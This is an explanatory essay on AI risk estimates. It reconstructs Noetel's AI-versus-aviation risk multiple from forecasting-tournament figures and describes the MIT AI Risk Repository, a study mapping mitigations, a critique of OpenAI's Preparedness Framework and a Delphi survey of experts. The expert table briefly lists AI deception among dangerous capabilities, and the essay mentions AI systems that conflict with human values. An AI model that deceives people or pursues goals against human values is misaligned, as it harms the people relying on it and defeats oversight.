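In January 2026, Noetel wrote that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, or 30,000 times according to AI experts. These figures are connected with SARA but do not come from its respondents. Noetel did not explain how he calculated them, but he quoted forecasts of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those forecasts match the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

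The tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gave the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, at 2.13%, and the chance of extinction, in which fewer than 5,000 people survive, at 0.38%. The first figure includes extinction, which leaves 1.75% for a catastrophe short of extinction.

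The following reconstruction assumes a population of 8 billion and a period of 75 years:

- Extinction: 0.38% × 8 billion = 30.4 million expected deaths
- Lesser catastrophe: 1.75% × 0.8 billion = 14 million expected deaths
- Total: 44.4 million over 75 years, or about 590,000 a year
- Compared with 150 aviation deaths a year: about 3,900 times as many

This is probably close to what Noetel did. The same method gives 28,000 when applied to the AI experts' forecasts, near his 30,000. He also compared the danger to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At 590,000 deaths a year, each crash would kill about 320 people, roughly a full plane.

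| Forecast for 2100 | Extinction | Catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Multiple of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% | 590,000 | 3,900 |
| AI, top fifth of superforecasters | 0.088% | 1.82% | 280,000 | 1,900 |
| AI, AI experts | 3% | 12% | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.074% | 4% | 500,000 | 3,300 |

The "top fifth" are the superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers, which is how the organisers scored questions that can't be checked for decades. Nobody knows whether this skill makes long-range forecasts more accurate, but using only this group's forecasts halves the multiple. Comparison with the nuclear row puts AI at about the same level of danger as nuclear weapons. That is alarming, but aviation is so safe that almost any global threat would seem far more dangerous by comparison.

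The calculation assumes that any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, the minimum under the definition, and it ignores smaller disasters. Both choices make the result too low. Spreading the deaths evenly over 75 years makes it too high for the present, because the forecasters thought most of the danger would come later. Their estimates for 2030 were 0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction, or about 11,000 expected deaths a year, some 70 times the number from aviation. The forecasts don't support Noetel's statement that Australians "currently face" the higher level of risk. However, they may be too low for 2026, because they closed a month before ChatGPT was released. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of more than 270 experts, has estimates for 2025 to 2030, which would be better to compare with current annual deaths.

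The two numbers also differ in kind. The aviation figure comes from counting people who died in crashes, while the AI figure is an average over possible futures, and most probably no such catastrophe will happen.

SARA's answers also don't show that Australians want aviation's level of risk to be the limit for catastrophic risk from AI. Many of the 94% who wanted AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial flights may have been thinking of a medical chatbot or a self-driving car. In the same survey, half did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for very large benefits. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, that risk is about 700 times the aviation figure. Assuming everyone answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse a risk hundreds of times higher. They probably meant that AI should be very safe, and had not worked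 out a maximum number of expected deaths.

Noetel's broader point would hold even if the multiple were far below 4,000. By the same arithmetic, AI is more dangerous than flying if the chance that it causes human extinction by 2100 is above about one in 700,000. Few people who take the possibility seriously would put the chance lower than that.

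## What has the work of cataloguing AI risks produced, and do experts agree with the public?

A survey can rank only the risks it lists. SARA and the Safe AI Campaign survey used different lists, which partly explains their different rankings. Researchers can choose from many published lists, but these overlap, leave out risks and use the same word for different problems. For example, "privacy" can refer to a chatbot leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching its citizens.

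*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered the risks from these lists into a public database and classified each by its cause and subject. The co-authors included Noetel and Jess Graham, who had both worked on SARA.

### How the team built the Repository

On 4 April 2024, the team searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic literature. They wanted documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks, so they excluded any that covered a single industry or a single kind of risk. They also excluded documents not in English.

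With later additions from citations and experts, the team had 17,288 documents to consider. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, software that learns from the reader's decisions and moves the most promising documents to the front of the queue. The team screened 7,945 and left the rest unread. This approach nearly failed because a bug in the software had put a paper they already knew was important several thousand places down the queue. They switched to a different model, which brought the paper up almost immediately.

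Of the 43 documents that qualified, only 21 came from the database search. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts' suggestions.

Five of the authors then copied each risk's name, description and page number into a spreadsheet, so that anyone can check an entry against its source. They kept the original wording where they could. Broad categories, such as "privacy risks", and the narrower risks listed under them got separate entries.

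### Classifying a risk

Some of the documents explained how AI risks arise, and others listed the harms. The team could not fit both into one scheme, so they made two. For each, they took an existing classification, tried it on the risks in the database, changed it where risks did not fit, and tried again.

The Causal Taxonomy has three parts: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment, when people start using the system. Each part also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains:

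- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations.

One entry in the database is about the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative AI models require. It can be classified like this:

1. **Entity:** Companies decide to build and run the models, which suggests "human". But the entry mentions no decision, and the team's rule was to code what the original authors wrote, so "other" is probably safer.
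2. **Intent:** Using up water is a side effect, which suggests "unintentional". The entry does not say so, and a strict coder would again choose "other".
3. **Timing:** Training a model uses energy before deployment, and running it uses energy afterwards. Slattery and colleagues give this entry as an example of "other".
4. **Domain:** It belongs under socioeconomic and environmental harm, in the subdomain for environmental harm.

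Only the timing code comes from the paper, and the other codes apply its definitions. The subject of a risk is often easier to identify than its cause, and two careful people could disagree about the first two steps.

### What the catalogue can't show

*The AI Risk Repository* contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks, sorted into 23 subdomains, when it appeared in August 2024. By April 2025 it had 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks and a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. It had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by the time Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed that as the latest version in August 2026.

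The 1,725 entries include repeats, because many documents list the same risk. Three of the frameworks are similar and share a lead author, Laura Weidinger, so one of her ideas could appear three times.

For the same reason, the number of entries on a subject does not measure how likely or severe the risk is. In the April 2025 version, 9% of entries were about AI systems that lack capability or robustness, and 1% were about competition between developers. Researchers may have written more about unreliable systems because they have had longer to study them. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or the way risks interact.

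The coding also rests on individual judgement. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders using the same definitions would reach the same answers, which the authors list as a limitation. Others have adopted the classifications anyway. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses involving AI, applies them to its reports automatically. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project with the MIT team, in which researchers mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

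The Repository is most useful as a checklist. The average framework covers eight of its 24 subdomains, so a regulator or survey designer who relies on a single framework will probably miss some risks.

### From risks to mitigations

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues extracted 831 mitigations, or actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The documents included the International AI Safety Report, a draft European code of practice and a Californian bill. The researchers chose well-known documents instead of searching systematically, and they call the result preliminary.

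| Category | Mitigations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Testing, audits, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk committees, whistleblower protection |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reporting, access for outside researchers |
| Technical and security | 101 | Protection against theft of models, content filters |
| Unclassified | 16 | "Safety culture", "avoiding hype" |

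The researchers tried using language models to speed up the work. They compared the models' output with their own reading of the same documents and found that the models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or missed some, so people did the extraction. The models were more useful for suggesting a category for each mitigation, because an author reviewed every suggestion and made the final decision.

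These counts need the same caution as the counts of risks. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 45% of the mitigations, largely because they contain long lists. Testing and auditing has 127 entries and whistleblower protection has ten, but the counts are no reason to prefer one to the other, and Saeri has recommended both. The researchers did not assess how well any of the mitigations work or what they cost.

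They also found that people use common terms inconsistently. All 13 documents discuss "risk management", but those that define it differ on what it includes. A law that only required AI companies to do risk management could therefore leave them considerable freedom to decide what that meant.

Saeri also helped to study OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses an "affordance analysis", which looks at what a policy requires, encourages or permits people to do. The conclusion in the title is about the policy's wording, and OpenAI may do more in practice than the wording requires.

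A change OpenAI made in April 2025 shows why the wording matters. The company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI has since published a separate document on how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework.

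### What 272 experts thought

The Repository did not estimate how likely or severe each risk was, so it could not help anyone decide which to deal with first. The team told VentureBeat, in *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, that the next phase of research should show which risks most concerned experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. Saeri is the first author, and Noetel analysed the data and wrote the first draft. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the authors say it did not influence the results.

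The researchers used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

The experts considered the Repository's 24 subdomains, but estimated severity only for those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than US$100 billion or caused democracy to collapse around the world.

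The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further mitigations specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
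|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the table means little, because the average severity of the five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Together they make up about 17% of the entries in the April 2025 version of the Repository, so they are not the risks researchers list most often.

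Pragmatic mitigations reduced the expected severity of all 24 risks, but none fell below a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance also stayed above 10% for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%). The large fall for competition may partly reflect the scenario's assumption that organisations make an effort to reduce risks, which a race discourages them from doing. The scenario did not name any policies, so the experts may have imagined quite different ones, and the figures are not estimates of what a particular law would achieve.

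### How much weight the estimates can bear

The 10% figure depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. A loss of US$100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, would qualify even if nobody died. The researchers had originally set the threshold at US$10 billion, but raised it when they realised that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The 10% is therefore not the probability of a million deaths or of extinction. The forecasters behind the aviation comparison gave much lower probabilities, but for a catastrophe that killed about 800 million people.

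The 18 probabilities also can't be added together, because a single event, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack during an arms race, could fall under several of the 24 headings.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let others nominate themselves. In the two channels where it could track responses, 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America.

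People who work on AI risk probably worry about it more than other AI specialists do, and those who volunteer for a survey about it may worry even more. Having them rate only risks in their own field could push the estimates up further. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this, and note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. The Delphi method can clear up misunderstandings between experts but can't correct a bias most of them share. The experts also disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, the figure that attracts the most attention.

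The study gives firmer evidence of whom experts hold responsible. They held developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible. They rated the public and AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but considered members of the public affected by AI only minimally to moderately responsible for most of them.

This is normal for a dangerous technology. Airline passengers are not responsible for inspecting the engines. Binding standards and liability make manufacturers and airlines protect them, but the authors argue that the equivalents for AI are new or missing. The definition of responsibility contributed to this result because it combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. Developers score highly on at least the last two almost automatically. Still, the experts' answer fits well with the Australian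 public's support for a regulator and low trust in companies to keep AI safe.

### Comparing experts with the public

| Subject | Australians, early 2024 | Experts, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Two of the highest concerns | Among the five most severe |
| AI that conflicts with human values | Part of the highest concern | Outside the top five, with about a 17% chance of catastrophe |
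| Job losses | One of the highest concerns | Outside the top five, but hard to mitigate |
| Competition between developers | Not among the main concerns reported | Among the five most severe |
| Surveillance | Near the bottom | Part of a common concern that also includes disinformation |

Experts and the public agree most clearly about cyberattacks and weapons. When the researchers asked all the experts to choose their top three concerns from the full list, 27% chose this category, more than chose any other. The two groups probably also agree to some extent about unsafe AI, because the experts' "dangerous capabilities" category includes harm from systems that are not aligned with human goals, which overlaps with what worried the public most.

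The experts and the public differ most obviously on jobs, but the difference is smaller than it looks. The experts did not place inequality and unemployment among the five most severe risks, but still gave it an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations. Someone who fears losing a job also has good reason to worry even if the national economy would cope.

Expert and public views on competition between developers are harder to compare because competition is mainly a cause of other risks, and SARA asked about bad outcomes. A person worried about an unsafe AI system may never have thought about the commercial race that led a company to release it too early, whereas experts on AI governance think about such races a lot.

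The experts' views on misinformation are closer to those of the Safe AI Campaign's respondents, who ranked it highest, than to those of SARA's respondents. The experts rated false information among the five most severe risks, and 22% chose large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence as a top concern. This further supports the Australian Government's early focus on disinformation.

A strict comparison of the two groups' priorities would be misleading. SARA covered 14 outcomes and the Delphi study 24 risks, and their categories do not match. Weapons and cyberattacks were separate for the public but combined for the experts, which made the experts' category more likely to rank first. The public said how concerned they were, while the experts estimated harm over five years. Even among the experts, concern and severity produced different rankings, with overreliance on AI eighth among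 their top concerns but 20th for severity. The surveys were also more than 18 months apart, and only one was confined to Australia.

Slattery and colleagues suggested using their classification to compare public concern across domains. Asking the public and experts about the same 24 risks would fix the mismatch between their lists. But most people would need an explanation of "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" before they could answer, and the examples in that explanation could affect how worried they said they were.
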